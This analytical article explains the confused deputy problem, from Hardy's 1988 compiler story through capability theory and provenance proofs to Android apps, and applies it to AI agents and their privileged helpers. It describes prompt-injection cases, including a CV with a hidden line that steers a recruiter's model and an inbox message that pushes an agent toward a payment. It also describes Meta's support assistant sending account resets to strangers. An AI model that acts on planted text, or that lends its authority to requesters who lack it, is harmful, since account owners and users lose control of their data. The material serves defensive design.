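# Privileged helper tools as confused deputies in AI agent toolchains

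## How a program gains power through a more privileged helper

A confused deputy is a program that carries out a request by using its own authority in a way nobody intended. The client that sends the request gets a result it could not have produced alone, without having to break into anything. Engineers encountered this problem on the shared computers of the 1970s, and it matters again because of AI agents, which are language models that work through tasks by calling software tools. An agent with few permissions often depends on helpers, which are programs that act for a client and have more authority than it does. Helpers include package installers (which add software to a machine), file converters, build servers (which turn source code into finished programs) and package proxies (internal servers that fetch packages from public registries and keep copies for machines without internet access).

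### Hardy's compiler

Norm Hardy named the problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using what he called "a nearly true story" from about 1977. It took place at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers and whose operating system protected files much as Unix does. A compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run, was stored in the system directory SYSX. Customers ran it from there and could name a file to receive optional debugging output.

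Tymshare's engineers also wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so they had the compiler write usage statistics to a file named STAT in the same directory. They hard-coded the file's name in the compiler. To let the compiler write there, they gave it what Hardy calls a "home files license". The operating system let any program with this license write files in its own home directory, which for the compiler was SYSX.

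SYSX also held BILL, the file that stored the billing information. A customer learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system to open the file for writing, and the operating system opened it because the compiler had a licence for SYSX. The debugging output overwrote the billing information, and Tymshare lost it.

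Hardy then asks who is to blame and considers the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse any file in another directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse names in SYSX, but the directory did not yet have that name when the programmers wrote the debugging code, and someone with proper access to SYSX might want output there. It could refuse the name BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and the compiler would need revising for each new one. The debugging code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the engineers granted the licence, for a different purpose and without touching that code. To notice the problem, they would have had to check every case where the compiler wrote a file.

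The operating system's check was not at fault either. It let the compiler write to BILL because the compiler had a licence to write in its home directory, and BILL was in that directory. Refining the rules made matters worse, because clauses that let more files open created holes in programs that had been secure, and restrictions broke programs that had worked. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

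The compiler had authority from two sources, the licence and the permissions of the customer who ran it. Its developers meant it to use the licence to write statistics and the customer's permissions to write debugging output. But a request to open a file did not indicate which authority it relied on, so the request succeeded if either one permitted it.

The engineers supplied that indication by adding a system call (a service that programs request from the operating system). It let a program "switch hats" and select one of its two authorities. If the compiler selected the customer's authority, its request to open BILL would fail, as it should. But some applications soon turned out to need more than two authorities. The system also had kinds of authority that did not concern files, and Hardy saw no obvious way to extend the call to them. The changes spread throughout the system.

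Hardy's answer was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and permits its use. The compiler would hold a capability to STAT. A customer who wanted debugging output would pass the compiler a capability to one of his own files, and the compiler would write the output there. Because the customer passes a capability instead of a file name, he cannot direct the compiler to BILL unless he already has a capability to it, in which case he could have overwritten the file without the compiler's help.

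Hardy adds that systems built this way were usually smaller than equivalent systems with access lists, and that they performed excellently. He gives no measurements, and he had a stake in these claims because he was senior architect at Key Logic, which had implemented a capability-based operating system, KeyKOS. His argument about the compiler does not depend on them, and a reader can check each step of it. The story is a single anecdote with altered details, so it can show how the failure happens but cannot be used to estimate how often it does.

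### Naming a thing and having power over it

A program's authority is what it can do to files, networks, accounts and other resources. The compiler had authority over every file in SYSX, plus whatever the customer could write. This was ambient authority, which applies to every action a program takes without the program choosing to use it for that action. The hat-switching call was an attempt to make that choice explicit.

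Designation means identifying a resource, for instance by a file name, a package name or a web address. The customer designated BILL by typing its name, which required no authority. A page from the free-software project GNU, *confused deputy*, describes the problem as a possible consequence of separating designation from authorization. Capabilities avoid this separation because a single object both identifies a resource and authorizes its use.

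An access list is a record, stored with a resource, of who may use it. The system compares this list with the identity of the program requesting access. Tymshare's licence was a mark on the compiler, not a list on BILL, but the check still depended on which program was requesting access, in this case the compiler. Hardy therefore treats the system as an access list architecture. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) rejects the common belief that access lists and capabilities are equivalent.

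### Agents, tools and planted text

An agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, together with the software that runs it. One part of that software, the agent framework, passes the model's tool calls to the tools and returns the results. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model receives definitions of the available tools and writes a structured request to use one of them. The software then executes the request, and the result, such as a file's contents or a search result, can influence the model's next step.

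Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources. The program on the tool's side of the connection is an MCP server. In their review, Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 tools that developers created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. They also note that a single tool call can involve several parties: the user who asked for the task, the model that chose the action, the software that holds the credentials, and the service that receives the request. Each may be a different entity with different permissions.

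Prompt injection is text in a web page, file or tool result that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (David C, 2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV that makes a recruiter's model approve them. The applicant does this without access to the recruiter's system. Database software can keep commands and data apart, but a language model receives both as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, call the failure "instruction boundary collapse".

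### The agent as deputy and the agent as client

Writers on agent security use "confused deputy" for two different arrangements, and which one applies decides where a repair has to go.

Sometimes the agent is itself the deputy, and someone who lacks its authority gets it to act. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines this using a set R of pairs, each matching a party with a resource it may use. A confused deputy occurs when an agent's action reaches a target and (agent, target) is in R but (user, target) is not. In the paper's example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks for everyone's salary, and the agent, which has access for administrative work, runs the query.

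The party who borrows the authority may be someone other than the user. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the confused deputy threat as an attacker who uses injected content to turn an agent's legitimate authority toward the attacker's goal. The user in such a case may well have all the rights that the agent exercises, but does not want the agent to exercise them.

Meta's support assistant was a deputy of this kind, and its failure in 2026 involved no hidden text. The assistant helped people regain access to locked Instagram accounts, and it could use Meta's authority over those accounts to trigger a password reset. People who did not own an account asked for the reset to go to their own email address, and the system sent it there. SecurityWeek reported in *Meta says 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse* that the accounts of the Obama White House and the retailer Sephora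 were among those taken over. Meta told the attorney general of Maine that 20,225 people were potentially affected. Its counsel indicated that the true number could be smaller, because some of the resets may have come from the rightful owners. Two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login, kept strangers out of the accounts that used it.

According to the Maine filing described in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026), the takeovers began around 17 April. Meta discovered them on 31 May. It disabled the assistant, removed the code path that let the assistant reset accounts, cancelled the outstanding reset links and reset the passwords of affected accounts.

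Explanations of the failure differ. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher interviewed by Krebs on Security (2026), compared such chatbots to human support staff whom a caller talks into granting access. Meta wrote that "the tool itself worked properly" and blamed a bug elsewhere in its code, which meant that nothing reliably checked whether the address belonged to the account. Meta had some reason to prefer the bug explanation, and its repair is consistent with either one. Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* accepts Meta's version but still classes the case as a confused deputy, because the requester's own permissions played no part in the decision. That classification holds under either explanation, even if the code accepted any address and nobody had to deceive the model.

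In the other arrangement, the agent is the client and has little authority. For example, an agent that can write only in one project folder calls an installer to add a package. The installer can write anywhere on the machine and reach the network. The agent has the role of Tymshare's customer, and the installer has the role of the compiler.

The helper can also be another agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an analytical framework for deploying agents across organisations, describes a case in which an agent that lacks a permission sends a request to one that has it, and the second agent accepts the request as a legitimate instruction. According to the framework, this happens because developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them. The framework also describes a variant in which the first agent configures and launches the more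 powerful one.

Conventional software produces the same result more simply. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) examines how MCP servers handle authorization and reports that, in the more common pattern, authorization happens once and the server stores the resulting credentials. In the paper's example, Facebook authorizes a server on the assumption that only Google's agents will call it. If the server does not distinguish between callers, any agent that can reach it works under Facebook's authorization, just as every customer gained the benefit of the home files licence.

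David C gives a reason to distinguish the two arrangements. He calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and argues that their problem, unlike the classical one, "may never be totally mitigated", because nothing inside a model separates instructions from data. His argument is about models, but an installer or a package proxy is ordinary software, and its developers can make it check who is asking and for what. The classical repairs are therefore still available when the agent is the client and the helper is not a model.

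These arrangements can also combine. A planted instruction steers an agent that has few permissions of its own, and the agent sends a request to a helper that has many. Whoever planted the instruction has then borrowed the authority of two deputies in a row. Removing the agent's permissions does not reduce the helper's.

### Three questions for any case

Definitions that look only at permissions catch too much. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) sets four conditions for a user U, a deputy D and a privilege (o, r), which is the right r over the object o:

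- U does not have (o, r).
- D has (o, r).
- U sends D a request.
- As a consequence of the request, D executes (o, r).

The loss of BILL meets all four conditions, but so does the compiler's everyday work. An ordinary customer had no right to write to STAT, the compiler had that right, the customer ran the compiler, and as a result the compiler wrote to STAT. Nobody would call that a confusion, since Tymshare granted the licence for exactly this purpose. Most useful helpers meet the conditions, because they exist to do what the client cannot. The two conditions in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* also fail to separate misuse from intended use.

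What separates STAT from BILL is who picked the file. Surapani and colleagues make a related point about agents: asking which credential a call used is not enough, and the system must also ask whose authority the call exercises, for what task and through which chain of delegation. For sorting cases, three questions do most of the work:

1. Whose authority did the action use?
2. Who designated the target?
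3. Which party did the check examine?

In the BILL case, the compiler's authority was used, the customer chose the file, and the compiler's permission was checked. This is the pattern of a confused deputy. The helper uses its own authority on a target chosen by the client or by someone who influences the client's request. Any check covers only the helper's permission, not whether this client may have this done to this target. The STAT case differs because the compiler's own developers chose the file. In the Instagram case, the authority was Meta's, the stranger chose both the account and the address, and no effective check tied that stranger to the account.

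Answering the third question requires some knowledge of what the helper is for. A package proxy uses its own network access to fetch whatever package a client names, and it may not check the client at all. If the operator meant every client to have every public package, the proxy is working as intended. If a client can make the proxy reach something the operator never meant clients to reach, the proxy is a confused deputy. If nobody recorded what the helper's authority was for, the questions may not settle whether it is a confused deputy, since two careful people can answer them differently.

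Ordinary flaws in privileged programs can do the same damage in a different way. For example, a malformed file might trigger a memory error in a converter and cause it to run code from the file. That code uses the converter's authority, but the converter is no longer carrying out a request that its developers provided for, so checking the client's permissions for a named target would not address the problem. Correcting the memory error would. Hardy's compiler had no such error. The two categories overlap when the flaw is itself a missing check on the client, as Meta described its own flaw. In that case, a programming mistake created a confused deputy.

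The Trojan horse, which Hardy calls the "companion problem", is the reverse of the confused deputy, in which a client gains the authority of the program it calls. A malicious program instead gains the authority of the user who runs it and uses that authority for its author's ends. The program's author chooses the target, but the permission check is applied to the user, who does have permission. An install script, which is code inside a package that runs automatically during installation, can be a Trojan horse. If the installer has more authority than the agent that called it, a malicious script gains that larger authority.

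An agent with too many permissions can do harm without a second party. If an agent that is allowed to delete a company's database deletes it by mistake, it has used its own authority on a target it chose, and the system checked the permissions of the right party. The owner can fix the problem by withdrawing the permission. *Delegation Without Trust* accordingly lists over-broad authority as a separate threat, in which an attacker who compromises a sub-agent can do damage beyond that sub-agent's task.

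Excess permission and confusion often occur together, as they did at Tymshare. The compiler needed to write to one file, STAT, but had permission to write to the whole directory. If it had been allowed to write only to STAT, it could not have destroyed the billing file, BILL. But a customer could still have named STAT as the file for debugging output and destroyed the statistics, and Hardy reminds anyone looking for a solution without capabilities that STAT needs protection too. Narrower permissions limit the damage a confused deputy can do, but it can still misuse the authority it keeps, and a helper with no more authority than its client would be of little use.

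## What theory proves about access lists, capabilities and provenance

Later researchers used definitions and proofs to examine Hardy's proposal to replace access lists with capabilities. Their results support the proposal when the client picks the target, but refute it when the client influences the helper in other ways.

### The access matrix and what it leaves out

Many people regard access lists and capabilities as two ways of storing the same table, the access matrix, which Butler Lampson described in 1971. Each row of the matrix stands for a subject (a user or program that acts) and each column for a resource. Miller and colleagues give a small example with three subjects and three files:

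| | /etc/passwd | /u/markm/foo | /etc/motd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | read | write | none |
| Bob | read | none | read |
| Carol | read | write | read |

An access list system stores each column with its file, so the list for /u/markm/foo names Alice and Carol. A capability system stores each row with its subject, so Alice holds one capability to read /etc/passwd and another to write to /u/markm/foo. Both systems store the same cells, so they look equivalent.

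Miller and colleagues object that the matrix is only a snapshot. It omits the rules for changing the cells and how a subject indicates which file it wants. An access list points from the file to the subject, so Alice needs another way to designate the file. This is usually a name that everyone on the system shares, and knowing it gives her no permission. A capability points from the subject to the file, so it can both designate the file and permit its use.

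The paper defines seven properties, lettered A to G, that separate the various systems. Two of them bear on confused deputies:

- **Property A, no designation without authority.** Any subject that can designate a resource thereby has the authority to use it. No access list system can have this property, because it keeps names and permissions apart.
- **Property D, no ambient authority.** A subject must select the authority it is using for each action. Unix file permissions lack this property. A program that asks to open a file presents no particular permission, and the request simply succeeds or fails.

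Property A implies property D, because if presenting a capability is the only way to designate a resource, every request also selects an authority. Property D does not imply property A. With ordinary keys, for example, a person must choose a key to open a door but can point to the door without having its key.

With property D alone, a compiler like Hardy's could hold one key for its own records and accept another from the customer for the debugging output. It would be safe only if its developers made it use each key solely for its intended purpose. A compiler that tried every key it held until one opened the file would be as easy to confuse as before. With property A, a customer could ask for output in the billing file only if they already had a capability to write there. Miller and colleagues conclude that the common kind of confused deputy, in which a malicious party designates a resource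 it should not reach, "simply cannot occur" in such a system, though they grant that no security model can prevent people from writing bad programs.

Their argument is informal, and it has critics. On a cryptography mailing list, Jerry, in *Do capabilities work?*, complained that the paper uses examples chosen to suit capabilities. According to the post, the confused deputy depends on ambiguity about which object an access list applies to at a given moment, and ambiguity about which people belong to a group at a given moment creates a mirror-image problem. Examples of the second kind would favour access lists. This is a fair warning against treating capabilities as better for every purpose, but two mechanisms that fail on different problems are still not equivalent.

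### What gets lost between three parties

Tyler Close's *ACLs Don't* (2009), a paper from HP Laboratories, goes further, arguing that access control lists (ACLs) cannot produce correct decisions when an interaction involves more than two principals, the parties whose authority a system tracks. It says the system does not retain the necessary information when one principal sends a message to another. A leading security conference rejected the paper, according to Close's page for it.

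Close illustrated the claim with three websites in a message to a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list in June of that year. A photo manager and a printing service keep files with the same storage service. To print a photo, the photo manager requests a new print job. The printing service creates a file at the storage service, gives the photo manager permission to write to it, and replies with the file's address. The photo manager then asks the storage service to copy the photo to that address.

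A dishonest printing service could reply with the address of a different photo that belongs to the photo manager. The storage service would check who sent the copy request, confirm that the photo manager may write to that address, and overwrite the photo. Every party would have stayed within its listed permissions. The storage service could not detect that the destination was chosen by the printing service, which had no permission to write there.

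Ian Hickson replied to Close that the fault lay in trusting input from a possibly hostile site. Close asked what check the photo manager should have made. It could compare the address with a list of its own photos, but it would then have to do the same for every kind of resource it controls, much as Hardy's compiler would have needed a list of every sensitive file. A deputy could instead check the requester's permissions, but policy or law may forbid it to know them, as Alan Karp pointed out in *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*, a discussion Miller (2026) started on a mailing list about capabilities. Karp's example was HIPAA, the American law on medical privacy.

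In Close's alternative, the web address is a capability because nobody can guess it and it grants access to anyone who has it. The printing service could hand over only addresses it already had, and it would not have the one for the photo. Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!* extends the argument to web browsers. A browser automatically attaches the user's login cookies to requests for a site, even when another page prompted the request. Web developers commonly respond by putting an unguessable secret in each legitimate form, and that secret works as a capability.

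Poor application design can still undo the protection, as Close conceded in December 2009 when Jonas Sicking objected that programmers might use a library that adds the secret to every request. Under the draft standard that Close supported, designers should grant permission to delete one particular resource, never permission to delete whatever resource a request names.

Close's conclusion applies to systems that base access decisions only on the immediate sender, not to systems that also forward a record of who chose each value. Surapani and colleagues describe the same loss of information in a chain of agents. A user authorizes an agent to summarize invoices, a message in the inbox asks for a payment, and the agent passes the request to a finance agent but leaves out the read-only restriction. The payment service receives a valid credential and can identify its caller, but it has no record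 that text in a message caused the request or that the user never authorized a payment.

### The region calculus

Rajani, Garg and Rezk replaced informal arguments with proofs in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016). They designed a tiny programming language, the region calculus, whose programs can do little more than read and write memory locations, branch and loop. Each location r has an owner, O(r), and separate capabilities for reading and writing it.

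Every command runs in a region ρ, which stands for a principal and sets an upper limit on the command's authority. Principals are ordered, and a higher principal may write to anything a lower one owns. A command in region ρ may therefore write to location r only if ρ ≥ O(r), where O(r) is the owner of r. The model does not restrict reading this way, and a command can use any read capability it has.

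Rajani and colleagues then give the language two semantics, meaning two sets of rules for running the same program:

- **Access control semantics** applies the write rule at the moment of writing. A command may obtain a write capability that it has no right to use, and may store it somewhere. The program stops only if the command tries to write with it.
- **Capability semantics** applies the rule whenever a command computes or reads a value. If that value is a write capability for a location the region may not write to, the program stops at once. A separate check at the moment of writing is unnecessary, because no command can have a capability it may not use.

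The capability semantics enforces property A as a program runs, but it has to check every value to do so. It works even if a program can guess capabilities, because a guessed capability must pass the same check. Rajani and colleagues modelled the rule on a mechanism in the Firefox browser that intercepts objects passing from one website's code to another's.

Their first theorem, proved by checking each rule of execution, is that access control semantics allows every step that capability semantics allows. The converse is false, so access control permits strictly more programs. Suppose a region may write to location r1 but not to r2, and its only command stores the write capability for r2 in r1. Under access control the program finishes, because it writes only to r1, but under capability semantics it stops as soon as it computes the capability for r2.

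It does not permit more unauthorized writes. A second theorem shows that, under either semantics, a region can change a location only if it ranks at least as high as the location's owner. Chander, Dean and Mitchell proved in 2001 that access lists and one version of capabilities are equivalent, but their model left out property A, so the two results are compatible.

The capability semantics is stricter than many real capability systems about handing over capabilities. Hardy's remedy relies on a client handing a helper a capability, which the helper may then use in most such systems. In the region calculus, a fixed policy still applies, and the handover fails if the helper ranks below the owner of the location. The theorem about permissiveness concerns this stricter form of capabilities.

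### A definition of freedom from confused-deputy attacks

The write rule cannot exclude confused deputies, because a confused deputy is authorized to make the write. Rajani and colleagues therefore needed a separate definition of the attack, which they believed was the first formal one. It compares what an adversary achieves through the program with what the adversary could have achieved without it.

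Take a program with a gap into which an adversary can insert any commands, which then run with the adversary's own authority. Choose the set of locations that the adversary wants to overwrite. The program is free from confused-deputy attacks if, for every run that finishes and every location in the set, at least one of these conditions holds:

- **No adversary control.** The location ends with the same value whatever commands the adversary inserts.
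- **Direct adversary write.** The adversary's commands could have left that value in the location by running alone, with only the adversary's authority.

An attack exists when the adversary influences the value in a location and could not have produced that value alone. If the adversary could have written the value directly, the deputy contributed nothing.

A simplified compiler illustrates the definition. The compiler has the highest authority, and its caller stores a capability for the output file in an agreed location. Under access control, the caller can store a capability for a protected file there. The compiler then overwrites that file with contents that depend on the source program, so neither of the definition's conditions holds. Under capability semantics, the caller's own code stops when it tries to compute that capability. The proof thus confirms that Hardy's remedy works for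 the kind of failure he described.

This definition is too strict. In Rajani and colleagues' version of the story, the compiler also records a charge for each job, and a customer may legitimately change the charge by submitting a longer program. They therefore let programmers mark a region as endorsed, which means that its principal knowingly acts on someone else's behalf there. The revised definition applies only to stretches of the program without endorsed regions. The mark expresses the programmer's intention, and no theorem establishes that the programmer was right to add it.

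### Why capabilities do not prevent every attack

In the most instructive counterexample, the deputy makes only one decision. After the adversary's commands run, a deputy with high authority reads a true-or-false setting from a location the adversary may write to. The deputy writes 41 to a protected location if the setting is true and 42 if it is false. Its programmer hard-coded the protected location and both numbers.

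Suppose the protected location initially contains neither 41 nor 42, and the adversary changes the setting to true. Capability semantics allows this change because the adversary uses only a capability for the setting. It also allows the deputy to write 41 to the protected location, because the deputy has permission to write there. If the setting had been false, the location would have ended with 42, so the adversary controlled the result. The adversary could not have written either number there directly. Both conditions therefore fail, and the program contains a confused-deputy attack that capabilities do not prevent.

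Rajani and colleagues call this implicit designation. The deputy already has the capability, and the adversary influences how the deputy uses it. In explicit designation, the adversary supplies the capability, as the compiler's caller tried to do. The paper gives two other examples of implicit designation. In one, the deputy copies a value from a location the adversary controls into a protected one, much as a web server might pass a stranger's input into a database. In the other, a location the adversary can reach contains a capability for a protected location when the program starts. The deputy finds that capability and uses it to write a value the adversary chose.

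The result contradicts some broad claims for capabilities, but how many depends on what counts as a confused deputy. In the 2026 discussion that Miller opened, Karp defined one as a program that "uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else". By that definition, the deputy that writes 41 or 42 is not confused, because its own programmer designated the location. *Capability Myths Demolished* makes a narrower claim, about malicious parties who designate a resource, and the result does not contradict that claim either.

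Under either definition, the counterexample matters to someone building a helper. A build server might hold a single capability, for the address where it publishes finished programs. Its clients could not make it publish elsewhere, but they might still influence what it publishes.

### The price of a guarantee

A deputy can get a write capability for a protected location from code its programmer wrote, from memory, or from the adversary. Capability semantics blocks only the last route. To prove that capabilities prevent all attacks, Rajani and colleagues therefore had to assume that no unendorsed code with high authority contains a write capability for a protected location that interests the adversary, and that no memory location holds such a capability when the program starts.

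Under these restrictions, an unendorsed deputy never acquires authority that the adversary would want to borrow. The guarantee is sound, but Rajani and colleagues describe the restricted language as "useless for almost all practical purposes". Hardy's compiler could not keep its usage statistics unless its programmers endorsed the code that did so.

Provenance tracking, which records the source of each value so that checks can use it, needs weaker assumptions. Rajani and colleagues start from access control semantics and attach a label to every value. Constants in the program's code get the highest label. When a command reads a location, the system lowers the result's label if necessary so that it ranks no higher than the location's owner. Before an unendorsed region writes to a location, the system checks the labels of both the value and the capability that designates the location, and stops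 the program if either ranks below the location's owner.

This version tracks only explicit influence, meaning values that the program reads and copies. It stops the deputy from copying the adversary's value into a protected location, because the value carries a low label. Capabilities in the adversary's part of memory also carry low labels, which makes them harmless, so the proof no longer has to assume that they are absent. The proof still assumes that the code of unendorsed deputies and the protected part of memory contain no capabilities of interest to the adversary.

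Explicit tracking misses the deputy that chooses between 41 and 42, because the adversary influences which number is chosen and both numbers are constants with the highest label. Full provenance tracking adds a label for the program's current position. When the program enters a branch or loop, that label drops to reflect whoever influenced the condition, and it returns to its previous level when the branch or loop ends. Each write must also pass a check on this label. With that addition, Rajani and colleagues prove that every program in the language is free from confused-deputy attacks, whatever its starting memory.

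The paper compares the mechanisms on these attacks as follows. "No guarantee" means that the program violates the assumptions of the relevant proof.

| What the adversary does | Access control | Capabilities | Explicit provenance | Full provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a capability for a protected file | Allows | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Supplies a value that the deputy copies | Allows | No guarantee | Stops | Stops |
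| Sets the condition for the deputy's choice | Allows | No guarantee | No guarantee | Stops |
| Exploits a capability already in memory | Allows | No guarantee | Stops | Stops |

Full tracking also halts harmless programs, including one that contains no adversary commands and only chooses between two numbers based on a value from a lower-ranking owner. Explicit tracking lets that program run and is less demanding to implement, but it halts a harmless program that copies a value upward, which capability semantics allows.

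Full tracking over-blocks because it prevents confused-deputy attacks by enforcing a stronger property, non-interference, under which low-ranking data cannot influence high-ranking data at all. A program can be free from these attacks without satisfying non-interference. The guarantee does not cover endorsed regions, so a developer who endorses most of a helper's code gets little from it. CaMeL and other recent systems apply provenance tracking to agents.

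### A definition for agents, tested on Hardy's compiler

The permission-based definition in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* also covers intended uses of a helper's authority, because its only condition is that the agent has permission to access the target and the user does not. The paper's explanation of the formula is narrower, referring to a user who lacks permission for the "requested resource access".

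The following test on Hardy's compiler is an independent analysis, not a result from the paper. It treats the compiler as the agent and the customer as the authenticated user. The customer requested access to the billing file, BILL, but never to the statistics file, STAT. The formula has no term for who requested the target, so it classifies writes to both files as attacks.

The paper also has a wider notion of context, which might supply the missing distinction. The context of an action consists of the user's prompt, the agent's earlier actions and their results, its memory, the state of its environment, the authenticated sources and the permissions. An action is secure only if it satisfies four properties in that context. Applied to the compiler, they give these results:

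| Property | Write to BILL | Write to STAT |
|---|---|---|
| Task alignment: the agent's course so far serves an allowed objective | Holds | Holds |
| Action alignment: this action serves the user's objective | Holds | Fails |
| Source authorization: the instruction comes from an authenticated source, or the action serves the objective | Holds | Holds |
| Data isolation: the source of each argument may send data to the destination | Fails | Depends on attribution |

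Action alignment accepts the improper write to BILL and rejects the legitimate write to STAT, because the customer's stated objective includes debugging output in BILL but is not served by the usage statistics. Source authorization does not separate the two writes, because the customer and the system processes that supply the name STAT are all authenticated. The paper classes confused deputies as violations of source authorization, but its formula for that property tests only whether the source is authenticated, not whether the source has permission for the target.

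Data isolation detects the misuse of BILL because the customer supplied the file name but had no permission to send anything there. The result for STAT depends on who counts as the source of the statistics, which the compiler computed from the customer's program. If the customer counts as a source, the write to STAT also fails. If only the compiler counts, the write passes, but the check then ignores the customer's influence on the contents. Explicit provenance tracking has a similar gap when it ignores how data affects which branch a program takes.

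Even with the wider context, the write to STAT fails as the properties are written, because an action must satisfy all four and this one fails action alignment. Modestly extending action alignment to accept the operator's objectives as well would help, because collecting statistics would then qualify. The agent's memory can already include instructions from the operator, and the paper's account of direct prompt injection compares an agent's behaviour with an objective the developer set. With the compiler as the source of the statistics, the write to STAT would pass and the write to BILL would still fail. But the operator would have to record what the authority over STAT was for, just as programmers in the region calculus have to endorse the code that writes the bill.

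*Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) has a stricter rule, which gives each request a fixed set of privileges at the start and treats any later use of a privilege outside that set as invalid. Read literally, this blocks the writes to both BILL and STAT, since the customer's request carries neither privilege. One solution is to treat the statistics as a separate request that the compiler makes for itself. Karp's remark that the code updating the log acts "on behalf of the compiler, not the requester" supports that reading. Under this rule too, someone has to decide which lines of code belong to which request.

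### From the models to real helpers

One short counterexample was enough to show that capabilities alone do not prevent every attack, as Rajani and colleagues define attacks, because a theorem about the region calculus covers every program in it. Experience with working capability systems, however extensive, could not have proved that capabilities prevent every attack. But the definition covers only what an adversary can cause a deputy to write, so a deputy that discloses a secret file to a client without overwriting anything would count as free of attacks.

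Agents also depart from the assumptions of the region calculus, in which the deputy follows fixed rules, the regions run in a known order, and the adversary's commands occupy a marked place in the program. Surapani and colleagues point to three corresponding differences: the language model's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt, authority is spread across people, software and other agents, and the hostile request arrives inside a document or tool result instead of as an explicit call.

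Labels are also less useful inside a language model than in ordinary software. A model can draw on its entire input when it acts, so a cautious label for an action would have to reflect the least trusted text the model had read. Once the model had read one page from a stranger, full tracking would block every unendorsed privileged write. A more precise label requires knowing which input caused the action, and *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* calls this an open problem. The framework covers only one agent acting for one user. Its four properties fit the attacks in the 87 papers analysed, but the paper does not claim to have proved that the list is complete.

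A conventional installer or package proxy is easier to reason about, because its developers can determine which arguments came from the client. But the proofs still assume a complete record of who owns each resource and which code is meant to act for others, which operators of real helpers may never have written down. Inspecting helpers and counting failures is also the only way to learn how many helpers act on a target from a less trusted client without checking, and how often someone exploits them.

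## Installers, converters and build servers before AI agents

### Android apps that acted for other apps

In *Permission Re-Delegation* (2011), Felt, Wang and colleagues made a similar count for Android phones. Android treats each app as a separate and possibly hostile party. At the time, an app declared the permissions it wanted, such as use of the camera, and the user approved the list when installing it. Apps could also message each other, so an app that lacked a permission could ask one that had it to perform a protected action, and Android would check only the app that performed it. Felt and colleagues call this permission re-delegation and treat it as a special case of the confused deputy in which the authority comes from the user's approval.

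The study covered 872 apps: the 16 that came with every Android 2.2 phone, the 756 most popular free apps in the Android Market and the 100 most popular paid ones. Each app has a manifest, a file that declares its permissions and public interfaces. The researchers looked for apps that had permissions and let any other app send requests to a component that could run in the background. They found 320 (37%), including 11 of the 16 preinstalled apps.

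These apps were at risk but not necessarily vulnerable, because an app can check its caller while it runs, and the manifest does not show those checks. They seem to have been rare. Among 50 randomly chosen apps with public components, only one used such a check to protect a background component.

Felt and colleagues disassembled the at-risk preinstalled apps and searched for paths from a public entry point to a protected system function. They built attacks to test these paths and confirmed 15 vulnerabilities in five apps. All the attacks worked without any visible sign to the user. The true number of vulnerabilities was probably higher, because the search tool could not follow some common programming structures and the researchers tested only actions whose effects they could verify. The Android team confirmed and fixed several of the flaws.

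The phone's Settings app contained a confused deputy. When a user pressed certain buttons, the app's interface sent a message to another of its components, which switched Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or location tracking on or off. That component accepted the same message from any app, though its developers probably never meant it to serve other apps. On the three questions from Hardy's case, the authority belonged to Settings, the calling app chose what to switch, and Android checked only the permissions of Settings.

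Felt and colleagues found four more accidental deputies when they examined 20 randomly chosen apps by hand. One accepted a file's location and loaded the file as an update to itself. Its developer apparently expected only the browser to supply the location, but any app could do so.

### Reducing a helper to its caller's permissions

The study's proposed defence, IPC Inspection, takes its name from inter-process communication, the exchange of messages between running programs. When app R sends a message to app D, the operating system changes D's permissions before delivering it:

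P′(D) = P(D) ∩ P(R)

Here P is the set of permissions an app had before the message, P′ is the set afterwards, and ∩ keeps only the permissions that both apps had. The sender's permissions do not change. If an app with no permissions sends Settings a request to switch off Wi-Fi, Settings loses its permission to do so and the attempt fails. The rule also applies to chains of messages. If R1 contacts R2 and R2 then contacts D, D keeps only the permissions that all three apps had.

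Without further measures, a hostile app could disable another app by sending it messages. Developers can therefore specify which callers an app accepts. The system also normally starts a separate copy of the app to handle a message from a less privileged caller, so the copy the user is working with keeps its permissions.

IPC Inspection is a coarse form of provenance tracking that treats any message, whatever it contains, as influencing everything the recipient does next. It would therefore also stop a deputy from making a protected write after a message had told it which of two fixed values to use, a case that capabilities alone miss. Felt and colleagues rejected detailed tracking of data and decisions because it slowed programs more than tenfold and was likely to block too much. They rejected capabilities because a careless developer could still write a deputy that used its own capability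 instead of its caller's.

The prototype stopped every attack the researchers had built, but it also interfered with legitimate uses of helpers. Beer Cloud, an app that finds bars serving a particular beer, used a separate barcode scanner to read labels. Beer Cloud had no camera permission, so the scanner would lose its own when Beer Cloud called it. Beer Cloud's developer would have to request camera access that the app never used directly. The scanner already prompted the user before carrying out a request, so the restriction added no security.

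The preinstalled music player was harder to accommodate because it had to run as a single copy. An app that recorded which songs a user played would have needed four extra permissions to connect to it, some for player functions that the connection did not use. Of the 20 apps examined by hand, 11 deliberately served other apps, relied on them or did both, and might have needed changes. Felt and colleagues suggested asking the user for temporary approval in such cases, but did not implement this for Android.

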